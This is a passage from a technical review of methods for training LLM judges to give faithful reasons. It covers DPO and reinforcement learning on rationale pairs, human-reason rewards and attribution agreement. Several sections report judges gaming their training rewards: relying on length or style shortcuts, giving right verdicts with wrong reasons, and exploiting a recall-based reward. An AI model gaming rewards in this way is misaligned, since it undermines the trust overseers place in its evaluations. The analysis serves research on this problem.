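Ye and colleagues explain the effect as regularisation. A model that must also learn to write rationales is less free to fit the labels with a single shortcut. The content of the rationales may also matter, since a rationale for a correct solution can mention the calculation, which a bare label omits. Con-J also kept some of the judgment it had before training. In one test with the style bias, the untrained model was right on 85.6% of the cases where Con-J beat the scalar model, but on only 49.8% of those where Con-J did worse.

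The 9-point difference suggests that length still influenced some of Con-J's verdicts. The experiment did not measure whether the rationales mentioned length in those cases.

### Pairs for numeric scores

Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to scores from 1 to 5 in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained with SFT on scores and rationales. For each training input, the model wrote ten judgments, each giving the rationale before the score. The preference pairs used a judgment with the correct score as the chosen text and one with a different score as the rejected text.

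The two scores in each pair must also differ by a minimum amount. If the correct score is 4 and the model gives scores of 4, 5 and 2, a minimum of 1 allows the pairs 4–5 and 4–2, while a minimum of 2 allows only 4–2. The larger minimum worked better. On one benchmark, the correlation with human scores was 0.52 with a minimum of 2, 0.49 with SFT alone, and 0.46 with a minimum of 1. Rationales for a 4 and a 5 may be almost interchangeable, so pairing them can teach the model to distinguish between texts that give nearly the same reasons.

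Trivedi and colleagues trained the judge with one round of DPO on 5,000 inputs, then had the improved judge write new judgments for another 500 inputs and trained it on those. RewardBench measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses. The other columns give correlations with human scores on BiGGen Bench and with GPT-4's scores on Feedback Bench.

| Judge | RewardBench | BiGGen Bench | Feedback Bench |
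|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| After SFT | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| One round of DPO, 8,000 samples | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| One round of DPO, 5,000 samples | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Two rounds, 5,000 then 500 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

Feedback Bench has new instructions but comes from the same source as the training data. The other two benchmarks are new datasets, so the gain on RewardBench shows that the judging ability transfers. The second round added only 0.01 or 0.02 on each benchmark. The two single-round versions also differ by 0.02 on RewardBench, with the version trained on less data ahead, so a gain of this size may be noise.

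Trivedi and colleagues also had both judges answer without a rationale. On RewardBench, the DPO judge scored 0.74 and the SFT judge 0.69, so most of the improvement remained. On BiGGen Bench, where the judge gives scores, the correlation with human scores was 0.48 for both, so the improvement disappeared. The paper's text describes the DPO judge as much worse than the SFT judge in this test, but its table shows the DPO judge level or ahead. Writing reasons may therefore matter more when a judge chooses a point on a scale, but the differences are small, and the DPO judge was never trained to score without a rationale.

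The main evidence about the rationales themselves comes from three annotators who compared them. They preferred the DPO judge's rationales to the SFT judge's in 55% of cases, and to those of a judge trained by SFT on the best of several samples in 69%. The headline win rate of 62% appears to be the average of the two, which makes the improvement over ordinary SFT look larger than it was. These preferences also don't show whether either rationale supports its score.

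Trivedi and colleagues tried ranking pairs partly by the quality of the rationale, with the judge model rating its own judgments. This gave worse results than ranking by the correct score. Ranking by rationale quality can only help if the rater can recognise good rationales, and the model was a poor rater that favoured judgments awarding higher scores.

### Pairs with the same verdict and different reasons

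According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers of judge models have since moved from SFT and DPO towards reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) uses both SFT on judgments with correct verdicts and a reward at the position where the model writes its choice. Such a reward, like Con-J's labels, does not directly favour reasons that support the choice.

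Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, kept DPO but changed the pairs. Their method, DeCert, samples three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B for each comparison. If all the verdicts are right, DeCert pairs the best-reasoned judgment with the worst-reasoned one, as long as their quality scores differ by more than 0.25. In the same case, Con-J would use a false hint to create a wrong judgment.

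The quality score combines three checks. Soundness asks whether the claims are true and follow from one another, and coverage asks whether they address the important differences between the responses. Decision support is a strict form of verdict consistency. For each criterion *k*, the verified claims place the comparison in a range from L_k to U_k, where 1 means that response A is better, −1 that B is better and 0 a tie. If the rationale settles nothing about a criterion, its range is −1 to 1. With *v* = 1 for a verdict of A and −1 for B, and weights ω_k that add up to 1,

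support = ½ · [1 + v · Σ ω_k · (L_k + U_k)/2 − Σ ω_k · (U_k − L_k)/2]

For code, correctness has a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If a rationale establishes that A is more correct, finds a tie on instruction following and omits the other two criteria, the first sum is 0.40 and the second is 0.35. A verdict of A then scores 0.525 and a verdict of B scores 0.125, with the omitted criteria lowering both scores.

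When Sun, Bai and colleagues reversed verdicts and left the rationales unchanged, the consistency score fell noticeably in 95.5% of cases. The soundness score detected only 1.0% of the reversals, so checking facts cannot replace checking consistency. Coverage is the least reliable measure because it depends on a list of important issues from GPT-4o-mini, which found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had listed.

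In one training pair, both judgments correctly prefer an answer that light takes 6.62 hours to travel a certain distance over one that gives about five minutes. In the chosen rationale, the judge identifies the faulty conversion in the five-minute answer. In the rejected rationale, it accepts the five-minute result as correct and objects mainly to the presentation. Both rationales have a decision-support score of 1, so training on this pair teaches the model to find the right reasons rather than to make its reasons fit its verdict.

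About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs were same-verdict pairs. Sun, Bai and colleagues tested their effect by measuring how well the judge's reasons agreed with human reasons. The score was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the same-verdict pairs and 0.262 after training with them. Adding these pairs also raised accuracy on two new datasets by 3.5 and 6.2 points, counting a verdict as right only if the judge gave it in both response orders. Part of both gains may have come from the larger amount of training data. Still, this is better evidence than Con-J provides that rationale pairs can improve reasons, because the human reasons used to measure the improvement were not used to rank the pairs.

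Sun, Bai and colleagues used the public version of Con-J as a baseline. When they swapped the order of the responses on a different dataset, it kept the same verdict only 69.9% of the time. Some of the changes will be random, because they ran Con-J with sampling. Ye and colleagues had found that order made no significant difference to Con-J's average accuracy, but that average can stay the same while individual verdicts change. DeCert's Qwen judge kept its verdict 81.4% of the time, up from 67.9% before training.

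DeCert also reduced non sequiturs, where a conclusion doesn't follow from the stated reasons, from 21.5% to 3.3%. Requiring the judge to write observations and a result for each criterion may have helped. *RightDiff* (2026) attributes the stylistic shortcuts of untrained judges to the lack of a structured procedure.

Sun, Bai and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 comparisons to change an important fact. The share of rationales in which the assessment changed to reflect the edit rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for the Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for the Qwen judge. The rationales had evidently become more sensitive to the responses. But the test measures changes in the rationale, not the verdict, so a judge could describe the edited fact correctly and still decide on some other basis. Sun, Bai and colleagues caution that their results do not establish faithfulness.

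## Rewarding human-like reasons as well as the right verdict

When a judge model chooses between two responses, bad reasoning leads to the right choice about half the time. Methods that sort rationales by their verdicts, such as Con-J's, therefore accept many bad ones. Several research groups have tried to filter these out by also comparing the judge's reasons with human ones. In the most detailed experiment, the judge's reasons became less like those of experts when only the verdict was rewarded, and more like them when human-like reasons were rewarded too.

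### How many bad rationales have the right verdict?

Suppose that 40% of a judge's rationales contain sound reasoning, which gives the right verdict 95% of the time. The other 60% are unsound and give the right verdict 55% of the time, slightly more often than a coin toss, because cues such as length have some connection with quality. Out of 100 rationales, we would expect:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
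|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 38 | 2 |
| Unsound reasoning | 33 | 27 |

Of the 71 rationales with a right verdict, 33 (46%) are unsound. With an open question, unsound reasoning might reach the right answer only 5% of the time, and then 3 of 41 rationales with a right answer (7%) would be unsound. Exam marks fall in between. If unsound reasoning gives the right mark 30% of the time, 18 of 56 rationales with a right mark (32%) would be unsound.

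If we build DPO pairs from the data in the table by randomly matching right verdicts with wrong ones, half the pairs contrast a sound rationale with an unsound one. In another 43%, both rationales are unsound, so DPO has no good reasoning to learn from in those pairs.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* points out that developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice problems or turn them into fill-in-the-blank ones. Developers of judge models can't do this, because a judge model's task is to choose between two responses.

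The same study measured how often right verdicts come with flawed reasons, using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compare chatbot responses and explain their preferences. This process-outcome mismatch was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family. On 500 mathematics problems, the mismatch was extremely low for every model tested.

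In one of the study's examples, a judge correctly prefers one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both answers factually correct and chooses the winner for its structure. The human critic preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

The gap between the two tasks fits the arithmetic above, but part of it may come from how the study defined a flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared mathematics solutions with a reference solution and judges' critiques with a human critique, so a sound critique that raised different points from the human one could count as flawed. This seems to have been uncommon, since the labels from comparing main arguments matched hand-made labels on 45 of 49 critiques. When Gemini judged the critiques without the human ones, its labels matched on only 36.

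### Scoring a list of reasons

Wang and colleagues, whose measure of agreement with human reasons appeared at the start of this report, are mostly members of Alibaba's Qwen team. Their benchmark contains 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, each with about 4.4 reasons that GPT-5 extracted from experts' explanations. The matching model scores each match from 0 to 1.

If s_ij is the score for human reason *i* and judge's reason *j*, and π is a set of one-to-one matches, the agreement for one comparison is

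agreement = max over π of Σ s_ij / (number of human reasons)

Suppose the experts rejected an advertisement because it doesn't name the product and because it is too long. The judge gives one broad reason, "it breaks the rules on naming and length", which scores 0.75 against each of the experts' two reasons. If that reason could match both, agreement would be 1.5/2, or 0.75. The one-to-one rule lets it match only one, so agreement is 0.75/2, or 0.375.

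Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini in the "Tips" example held across the benchmark, where o3-mini chose the right response about as often as o3 but scored almost 50% lower for its reasons.

A score of 0.4 is hard to judge because Wang and colleagues don't report how many of one expert's reasons another expert would give. The human lists can combine comments from three annotators, while the judge has to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five. The scores seem fairly stable, though. Two matching models gave almost identical results, and the judges ranked similarly on creative writing, which had other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

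But a high score doesn't mean the reasons support the verdict. In the "Tips" example, one of the experts' four points is that the winning response omits the idea of playing in advance. o3 received credit for mentioning this, although it counts against the response o3 chose.

### Multiplying the two rewards

Wang and colleagues then used the human reasons for training. Their method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each comparison, the judge writes eight new judgments and each receives a reward. Training makes judgments with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

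advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The verdict reward is 1 if the choice matches the human label and 0 otherwise. The reward for reasons is average precision, which depends on the number of matches and their positions in the judge's list. For each matching reason, we calculate the fraction of reasons up to and including it that match. We then add these fractions and divide by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth match instead, the reward is 0.36. The judge therefore gets a higher reward for putting the important reasons first.

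The final reward is the product of the two. A simplified group of four judgments shows the effect.

| Reward for reasons | Verdict | Advantage, verdict reward alone | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | right | +0.58 | +1.66 |
| 0.2 | right | +0.58 | −0.09 |
| 0 | right | +0.58 | −0.79 |
| 0.5 | wrong | −1.73 | −0.79 |

Training on the verdict reward alone reinforces all three judgments with the right verdict equally, including the one with no human-like reasons. Training on the product discourages that judgment as strongly as the one with the wrong verdict. If every verdict in a group is right, the verdict reward gives each judgment an advantage of zero, but the product can still favor judgments with more human-like reasons.

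The next table gives the agreement with human reasons before and after training.

| Test set | Before training | Verdict reward alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

On HelpSteer3, agreement reached 37% with both rewards, compared with 25% before training and 21% with the verdict reward alone. On creative writing, the gain over the untrained model was only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit there came from preventing the decline that verdict-only training caused.

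The HelpSteer3 figure may also be somewhat too high. The training reasons and the benchmark come from the same dataset, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the benchmark comparisons out of training. The reward and the test also both compare the judge's reasons with human ones, so the judge was trained on the same kind of measure used to test it.

The verdicts provide better evidence of transfer, since Wang and colleagues tested them on two other datasets. The larger judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice small differences and resist being swayed by style, and 82.0% on JudgeBench, which contains hard knowledge and reasoning questions. With the verdict reward alone, it scored 84.9% and 75.7%. The smaller judge improved by 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench. Rewarding good reasons evidently did not make the verdicts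 less accurate.

### Why the verdict reward made the reasons worse

Agreement with human reasons declines under verdict-only training, contrary to what we would expect from the example with 100 rationales. In that example, sound reasoning earns the verdict reward 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 55%, so training should make sound reasoning more common. Agreement can fall only if something else earns the reward nearly as often.

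Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge stopped doing laborious checks and relied on easier cues that earned almost the same reward. The two versions received nearly identical verdict rewards during training, but the verdict-only version's reasons got steadily worse. Their explanation is plausible for HelpSteer3, where even strong judges match the human label at most slightly more than 80% of the time. If a superficial cue is right 75% of the time, careful checking adds little reward.

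Training also changed the wording of the reasons. A language model labelled 18% of the untrained judge's reasons as praise for one response without a comparison. The share rose to 62% after training with the verdict reward alone, but fell to 0.05% after training with the product. Part of that fall probably reflects the format of the human lists. Wang and colleagues had told GPT-5 to keep specific problems and discard neutral or general remarks, so a judge that learns to match the lists will learn to write about faults.

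A judge can also give valid reasons and still get a low agreement score. In one example, two responses describe the moves of a video-game character. The experts objected that the second response got the game's name wrong, formatted its lists inconsistently and left out a section. After verdict-only training, the judge pointed out that the second response misspelled the character's name and that the first had all the required sections. Its agreement score was 0, although the misspelling was real. The same judge also scored 0 in another example, but there it made a real mistake by praising a command-line option that the experts had identified as incorrect or nonexistent.

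Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean right verdicts with wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model has goals different from its developers' and behaves well during training so that it can pursue those goals later. This experiment did not look for such goals.

### A second experiment, with machine-written reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use the more fitting term "spurious correctness". They also trained judges by reinforcement learning, but gave a reward of 1 only if the verdict was right and another model found that the judge had identified the main points in a reference explanation. Otherwise the reward was 0.

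The table gives the results on HelpSteer3 for two sizes of Qwen3. The last two columns show the share of right verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference.

| Training | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 14B | Unmatched reasons, 8B | Unmatched reasons, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 74.1% | 45.8% | 40.0% |
| Verdict reward alone | 72.9% | 75.5% | 44.6% | 46.9% |
| Verdict and reasons | 73.1% | 76.3% | 34.6% | 29.2% |

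When trained with the verdict reward alone, the larger judge became more accurate but gave worse reasons, while the smaller one barely changed. On two other datasets, verdict-only training increased the share of unmatched reasons by about 9 points for the larger judge and by 1 to 2 points for the smaller one. The decline that Wang and colleagues found therefore also occurs outside their set-up, but its size varies a lot.

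Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, using human comments where they existed. For datasets with only verdict labels, it was given the correct verdict first, so these explanations could include invented justifications like those Con-J's hints may produce. Gemini 3 Pro also decided which reasons matched in the final tests. Its own judgments had the lowest rate of unmatched reasons, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, perhaps partly because they resembled the references it had written.

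Lai and colleagues also used the judges to train a chat model. The model averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks with the larger judge trained on verdicts and reasons, and 59.4 with the one trained on verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues found that a chat model wrote better creative text when it learned from their product-trained judge. Developers therefore have a practical incentive to care about a judge's reasons even if nobody reads them.

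### When most of the data has no human reasons

Human explanations are expensive, and most preference datasets contain only verdict labels, so *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains an additional model to predict how well a judge's critique would match a human one. A right verdict earns 1 plus a bonus for good reasons, and a wrong verdict earns 0. Unlike the multiplicative reward used by Wang and colleagues, this still rewards a right verdict with poor reasons.

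The bonus improved the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks. The study reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points.

Adding the bonus for human-like reasons only where human critiques existed, and rewarding the verdict alone elsewhere, produced worse results than rewarding the verdict alone throughout. The study measured similarity to human reasons with an F1 score, which penalises irrelevant reasons, because rewarding only the share of human reasons found tended to let the judge exploit the reward.

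More recent work generalizes the human reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into criteria that can be reused on comparisons labeled only with a verdict. *RightDiff* rewards a judge for identifying the right differences between the responses before it derives criteria and chooses one.

### What carries over to DPO

The experiments above used reinforcement learning on groups of new judgments, whereas DPO learns from pairs that are usually fixed in advance. DPO may therefore not produce gains of the same size, and pairs sorted by verdict may not lower agreement with human reasons in the same way.

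The selection problem does carry over, because it arises before training. If a developer chooses rationales by verdict alone, the chosen set will include shortcuts that give the right verdict, whichever algorithm comes next. The solution also carries over. Even when every verdict in a group is right, the product gives some judgments a higher reward than others, and a developer can pair the highest-scoring judgment with the lowest-scoring one.

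Sun, Bai and colleagues did this with DeCert, though they ranked the judgments by argument quality rather than by human reasons. As the previous section reported, adding pairs with the same verdict raised the judge's scores for agreement with human reasons. Those scores use average precision, so they aren't comparable with the 37% above. Even without these pairs, agreement rose slightly, so DPO did not cause the decline seen in reinforcement learning. But this doesn't test sorting by verdict alone, because the method also uses argument quality to select the best right judgment and the worst wrong one for the remaining pairs.

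### Follow-up questions as a test of the rationale

*Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) introduced CREST, an earlier method that uses no human reasons to rank rationales with the same answer. It was developed for multiple-choice questions on logic, science and common sense. The model writes 16 rationales for each question and answers the question from each one. It then rereads each rationale and answers a separate follow-up question for each option about whether that option is correct.

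Suppose a question has four options and B is right. If a rationale explains why B is right and the others are wrong, the model should answer all four follow-up questions correctly. If the rationale states only that B fits the passage well, the model may also accept D and get three out of four. Both rationales lead to answer B, but the first supports it better.

Lee and colleagues first trained the model by SFT on rationales with the right answer and enough correct follow-ups. They then applied DPO to a mixture of pairs, some ranked by the original answer and some by the number of correct follow-ups. On the logic questions, DPO raised accuracy from 66.1% to 69.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 67.9% to 70.0% for Gemma 7B. The gains on the other two datasets ranged from 0.2 to 2.1 points. Llama scored 77.4% on the logic questions when trained to give only the answer, so accuracy alone would not justify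 having it write rationales.

GPT-4o also rated the logic and robustness of rationales for 100 questions. Robustness here means reasoning that generalises and doesn't contradict itself.

| Training | Correctness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered rationales | 3.28 | 2.92 |
| Then DPO, pairs ranked by the answer alone | 3.41 | 2.81 |
| Then DPO, mixed pairs | 3.51 | 2.95 |

Correctness rose and robustness fell after training on pairs ranked by the answer alone, much as correctness and consistency diverged in Con-J. Adding the follow-up pairs seems to have prevented the drop in robustness. But differences of about 0.1 on 100 questions could easily be chance, so these results are suggestive at most.

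The follow-up score roughly measures verdict consistency, but only for rationales with the right answer. Suppose a question has five options and a rationale argues clearly for a wrong one. A model that follows the rationale will accept that option, reject the right one and correctly reject the other three, for a score of 3. About 60% of the wrong-answer rationales for the common-sense questions scored exactly 3, so many of them may have been coherent defences of the wrong answer, like the ones judge models write. CREST would rank such a rationale below a less coherent one that happened to score 4.

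As with the Con-J rationales given to a weaker judge, a rationale may pass the test just by stating a conclusion such as "The answer is B", even if the reasons before it are weak.

### Human-like reasons can still be unfaithful

Wang and colleagues want a judge's reasons to "structurally necessitate its final label". Their reward multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict, but neither score depends on whether the verdict follows from the reasons. When both scores are high, the reasons will usually support the verdict, because the experts' reasons mostly support the experts' choice.

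When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, its verdicts began to contradict them. The judge could evidently learn to write human-like reasons without using them to choose a winner. Adding a reward for the right verdict discourages such contradictions, but a judge could also avoid them by learning to list the faults an expert would list and, separately, to pick the winner by some other cue.

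Outputs A and D in the vinegar example would therefore both receive full credit under this reward, even though D's mark is based on the answer's length. Comparing the outputs with human reasons wouldn't reveal this difference, because the experts' explanations describe only how the experts chose.

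## Pairs ranked by which input words drove the answer

Admoni and colleagues ranked explanations by attribution agreement, which measures how similarly the words of the question influenced the answer and the explanation. They did not compare the explanations with human ones. DPO on the resulting pairs raised attribution agreement in two Llama models, usually by two or three points on a scale with a maximum of 100. The gains carried over to new datasets but mostly did not carry over to other ways of estimating influence. In five of eight comparisons, most of the gain came from a change in how the model answered rather than in how it explained.

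### Five explanations of one answer

Admoni and colleagues, whose study also appears under the title *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*, used multiple-choice questions from four public datasets. ECQA and CODAH test common sense, and ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge test school science. The model answered a question, then received the question again with its answer and wrote five brief explanations. The explanation with the highest attribution agreement became the chosen text, and the one with the lowest became the rejected text.

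Both explanations in a pair defend the same answer, so a model can't fit these pairs by learning which answer is right. It can still fit them by learning differences in length or style, or by memorising chance patterns in the ranking.

### Estimating influence by removing words

The main experiments used LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced this method to explain any classifier without access to its internals. LIME removes random sets of words from the input, records how the output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. Each word's weight in the formula is its estimated influence on the output.

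Suppose a model answers "windy" to a question about boats, and the log-probability of that answer is −0.5. Without the word "sails" it is −2.5, without "boat" it is −1.0, and without either it is −3.0. Removing "sails" lowers the log-probability by 2.0 and removing "boat" lowers it by 0.5, whether or not the other word is present, so these are the words' weights. Real effects rarely add up this exactly, so LIME fits the weights that best match the results, with versions closest to the original text counting most.

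For an explanation, LIME estimates how much each word in the prompt affects the log-probability of the whole text. Admoni and colleagues replaced random sets of words in the prompt with a padding token, 500 times for each text, and measured how probable the original text remained. Each question requires six LIME runs, one for the answer and five for the explanations.

LIME chooses which words to remove at random, so a second run can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this noise, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook it. The noise is especially concerning when a developer keeps only the highest and lowest of five scores, since an explanation can receive either one by chance.

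### Estimating influence from gradients

Admoni and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a form of integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly, so it can miss an important input if the output has levelled off. In one example from the 2017 paper, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, even though *x* produced the whole rise.

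Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a neutral baseline *x′* and moving to the actual input in a straight line. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance covered:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so *x* receives a credit of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full rise in the output. The inputs' credits add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual input. For text, the inputs are the vectors that represent the words.

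The two methods can disagree even on a simple function. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is smaller at every point on the path. LIME would give the two inputs equal weight, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to compare their method with another that splits the credit equally, and concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

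For generated text, researchers must also choose which inputs can receive credit. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for such text have no fixed meaning until this choice is made. In one of Nguyen's tests, which explained each next word from everything before it, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. Admoni and colleagues give credit only to words in the question and its options, because the answer and the explanation share these inputs. This suits their comparison, but it doesn't measure how much an explanation depends on its own earlier sentences or on the stated answer it is meant to justify.

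### From word weights to a ranking

To compare an answer with an explanation, Admoni and colleagues rank the words by weight for each and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks and *m* is the number of words. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table ranks four words from the boat question, where 4 is the most influential. One explanation of "windy" is that wind fills the sails, and the other contrasts windy weather with a calm sea.

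| Word | Answer | "Wind fills the sails" | "Unlike a calm sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sails | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| windy | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| boat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| sea | 1 | 1 | 4 |

For the sails explanation, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For the sea explanation, they add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The sails explanation would be the chosen text.

In a real example from ECQA, the smaller Llama model chose "windy", and its best and worst explanations differed in much the same way as in this example. Their correlations were 0.25 and 0.08, so even the best one matched the answer only loosely.

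Spearman's correlation ignores how large the weights are. An explanation that swapped only "boat" and "sea", the two least influential words, would also have scored 0.8. A real question has dozens of words with weights near zero, and their order affects the score as much as the order of the few influential ones.

Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation to cosine similarity, which takes the size of the weights into account, because Spearman correlation separates the five explanations better. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, the average cosine similarity (multiplied by 100, like all the scores below) was 7.70 for the worst of five explanations and 8.67 for the best. The Spearman scores were 5.07 for the worst and 31.76 for the best.

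A wide spread may also be noise. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 60 words has a standard deviation of about 13 points on this scale. If the scores are roughly normal, the gap between 5.07 and 31.76 implies a standard deviation of about 11 points among explanations of the same answer, so random variation in the word ranks could account for much of the spread. With integrated gradients, which involves no random removals, the gap between worst and best was only 15 points. Running LIME twice on the same explanations would show how often the same one scored highest.

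### A small gain on the training dataset

Admoni and colleagues trained each model separately on ECQA and on ARC-Easy, and tested it on held-out questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, measured with LIME.

| Training | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 18.22 | 31.30 |
| DPO | 7.86 | 20.58 | 33.45 |
| SFT on the chosen explanations | −3.46 | 10.68 | 24.47 |

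DPO raised the mean by 2.36 points, well outside the stated margins of about ±0.2, so the pairs must contain some signal that applies to new questions. But the best of five explanations from the untrained model scored 13.08 points above that model's average, and DPO closed only about 18% of that gap. Keeping the best of five would raise the score much more, but would require running LIME on every question. Part of the best-of-five advantage is luck in the LIME estimates, so the 18% may understate what DPO achieved.

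Admoni and colleagues mostly report relative gains, which look much larger than the gains in points. On ECQA, they give improvements of 57.2% for the worst explanation, 13.0% for the mean and 6.9% for the best, and conclude that training helped the weakest explanations most. In points, the gains are 2.86, 2.36 and 2.15. The weakest explanations did gain slightly more, but the percentages differ so much mainly because the starting scores were different.

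Percentage changes are not meaningful for scores this close to zero. On ARC-Easy, the worst-case score for the same model rose from −1.90 to 1.76, which Admoni and colleagues report as a gain of 92.6% and describe as nearly doubling. They appear to have divided 1.76 by 1.90, ignoring the minus sign. By that calculation, a rise from −1.90 to 0 would be a gain of 0%. The score actually rose by 3.66 points, from a slightly negative correlation to a slightly positive one.

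They also repeated the ECQA experiment with a model from another family, Qwen 2.5 7B, and reported that "the trends hold". The worst-case score rose from 10.83 to 10.87 and the best from 36.98 to 37.02, but the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24, about twenty times as much as either gain. Cosine similarity rose by at most 0.13 points. These results give almost no reason to expect the method to work on Qwen, though a single trained model isn't enough to rule it out.

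Training barely changed how plausible human readers found the Llama models' explanations. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations from 1 to 3, with averages of 2.92 before training and 2.88 after. We would expect this if the ranking depends on what influenced the text rather than on how convincing it is. Attribution agreement was unrelated to whether the answer was right. On ECQA, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 18.6 for correct answers and 18.2 for wrong ones.

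### Why did imitation make agreement worse?

SFT used the same chosen explanations as DPO, yet the mean fell by 7.54 points. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the contrast with a rejected explanation is essential. That would explain why SFT didn't help, but not why imitating high-scoring explanations made the model so much worse.

One possible reason is that SFT moved the model further from its starting point. The constant β in the DPO loss was 5.13, compared with 0.1 in the worked examples earlier in this report. For the margin to reach 3, the log-probability of the chosen text has to rise relative to the rejected text by only 0.58 when β is 5.13, but by 30 when β is 0.1. The DPO loss therefore put little pressure on the model to change further once it had separated a pair. The SFT loss has no such limit, and the SFT run used a somewhat higher learning rate for the same number of passes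 through the data. Running SFT on the rejected explanations would help to settle this. If agreement fell by as much, the cause would be imitation itself rather than the lack of contrast.

The chosen texts may also have been poor examples to imitate. An explanation can have the best score of five without mentioning the words that influenced the answer. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more direct approach to SFT. It uses an attribution method to find the most influential word, then builds the training explanation around that word with a template, so the property to learn is visible in the text.

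### When the trained model explains another model's answers

Training on explanations can also change a model's answers, so agreement could rise because the explanations follow the answers more closely or because the answers have moved closer to the explanations. Having the trained model explain the untrained model's answers controls for this, because those answers are fixed and only a change in the explanations can raise agreement.

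The table gives mean Spearman scores. Each row uses the same attribution method to rank the training pairs and to measure the result. The last column is the gain in the control divided by the gain when the trained model does both jobs.

| Method, model and dataset | Untrained | Control | Trained model does both | Share of gain kept in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 8B, ECQA | 18.22 | 20.22 | 20.58 | 85% |
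| LIME, 3B, ECQA | 22.52 | 22.65 | 24.71 | 6% |
| LIME, 8B, ARC-Easy | 12.01 | 15.01 | 14.88 | all |
| LIME, 3B, ARC-Easy | 20.72 | 21.53 | 23.16 | 33% |
| Gradients, 8B, ECQA | 42.52 | 42.65 | 43.66 | 11% |
| Gradients, 3B, ECQA | 36.72 | 37.17 | 41.90 | 9% |
| Gradients, 8B, ARC-Easy | 45.55 | 46.76 | 47.09 | 79% |
| Gradients, 3B, ARC-Easy | 43.15 | 44.02 | 46.24 | 28% |

The larger model kept most of its gain in three of four comparisons, so it seems to have learned to write explanations that fit the original answers better. The smaller model kept a third or less in all four. Almost all of its 5.18-point gain on ECQA, the largest in the table, came with the change in the answering side. These shares are rough because some gains barely exceed their margins of error.

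A change in how the model answers can still be an improvement. If the model behind output D began basing its score on the mention of vinegar instead of on length, its explanation would become faithful with the same wording. That could satisfy a developer who uses one trained model to both answer and explain.

But the two sets of weights could also converge for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Attribution methods have their own biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six of them on two small text classifiers, using inputs that included meaningless strings of full stops and commas. The plain gradient method strongly favoured the start of the text. If a trained model's answers and explanations both became more sensitive to word position, agreement would rise even though neither made better use of the question. The classifiers were much simpler than Llama, so this is only a possible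 explanation of the results.

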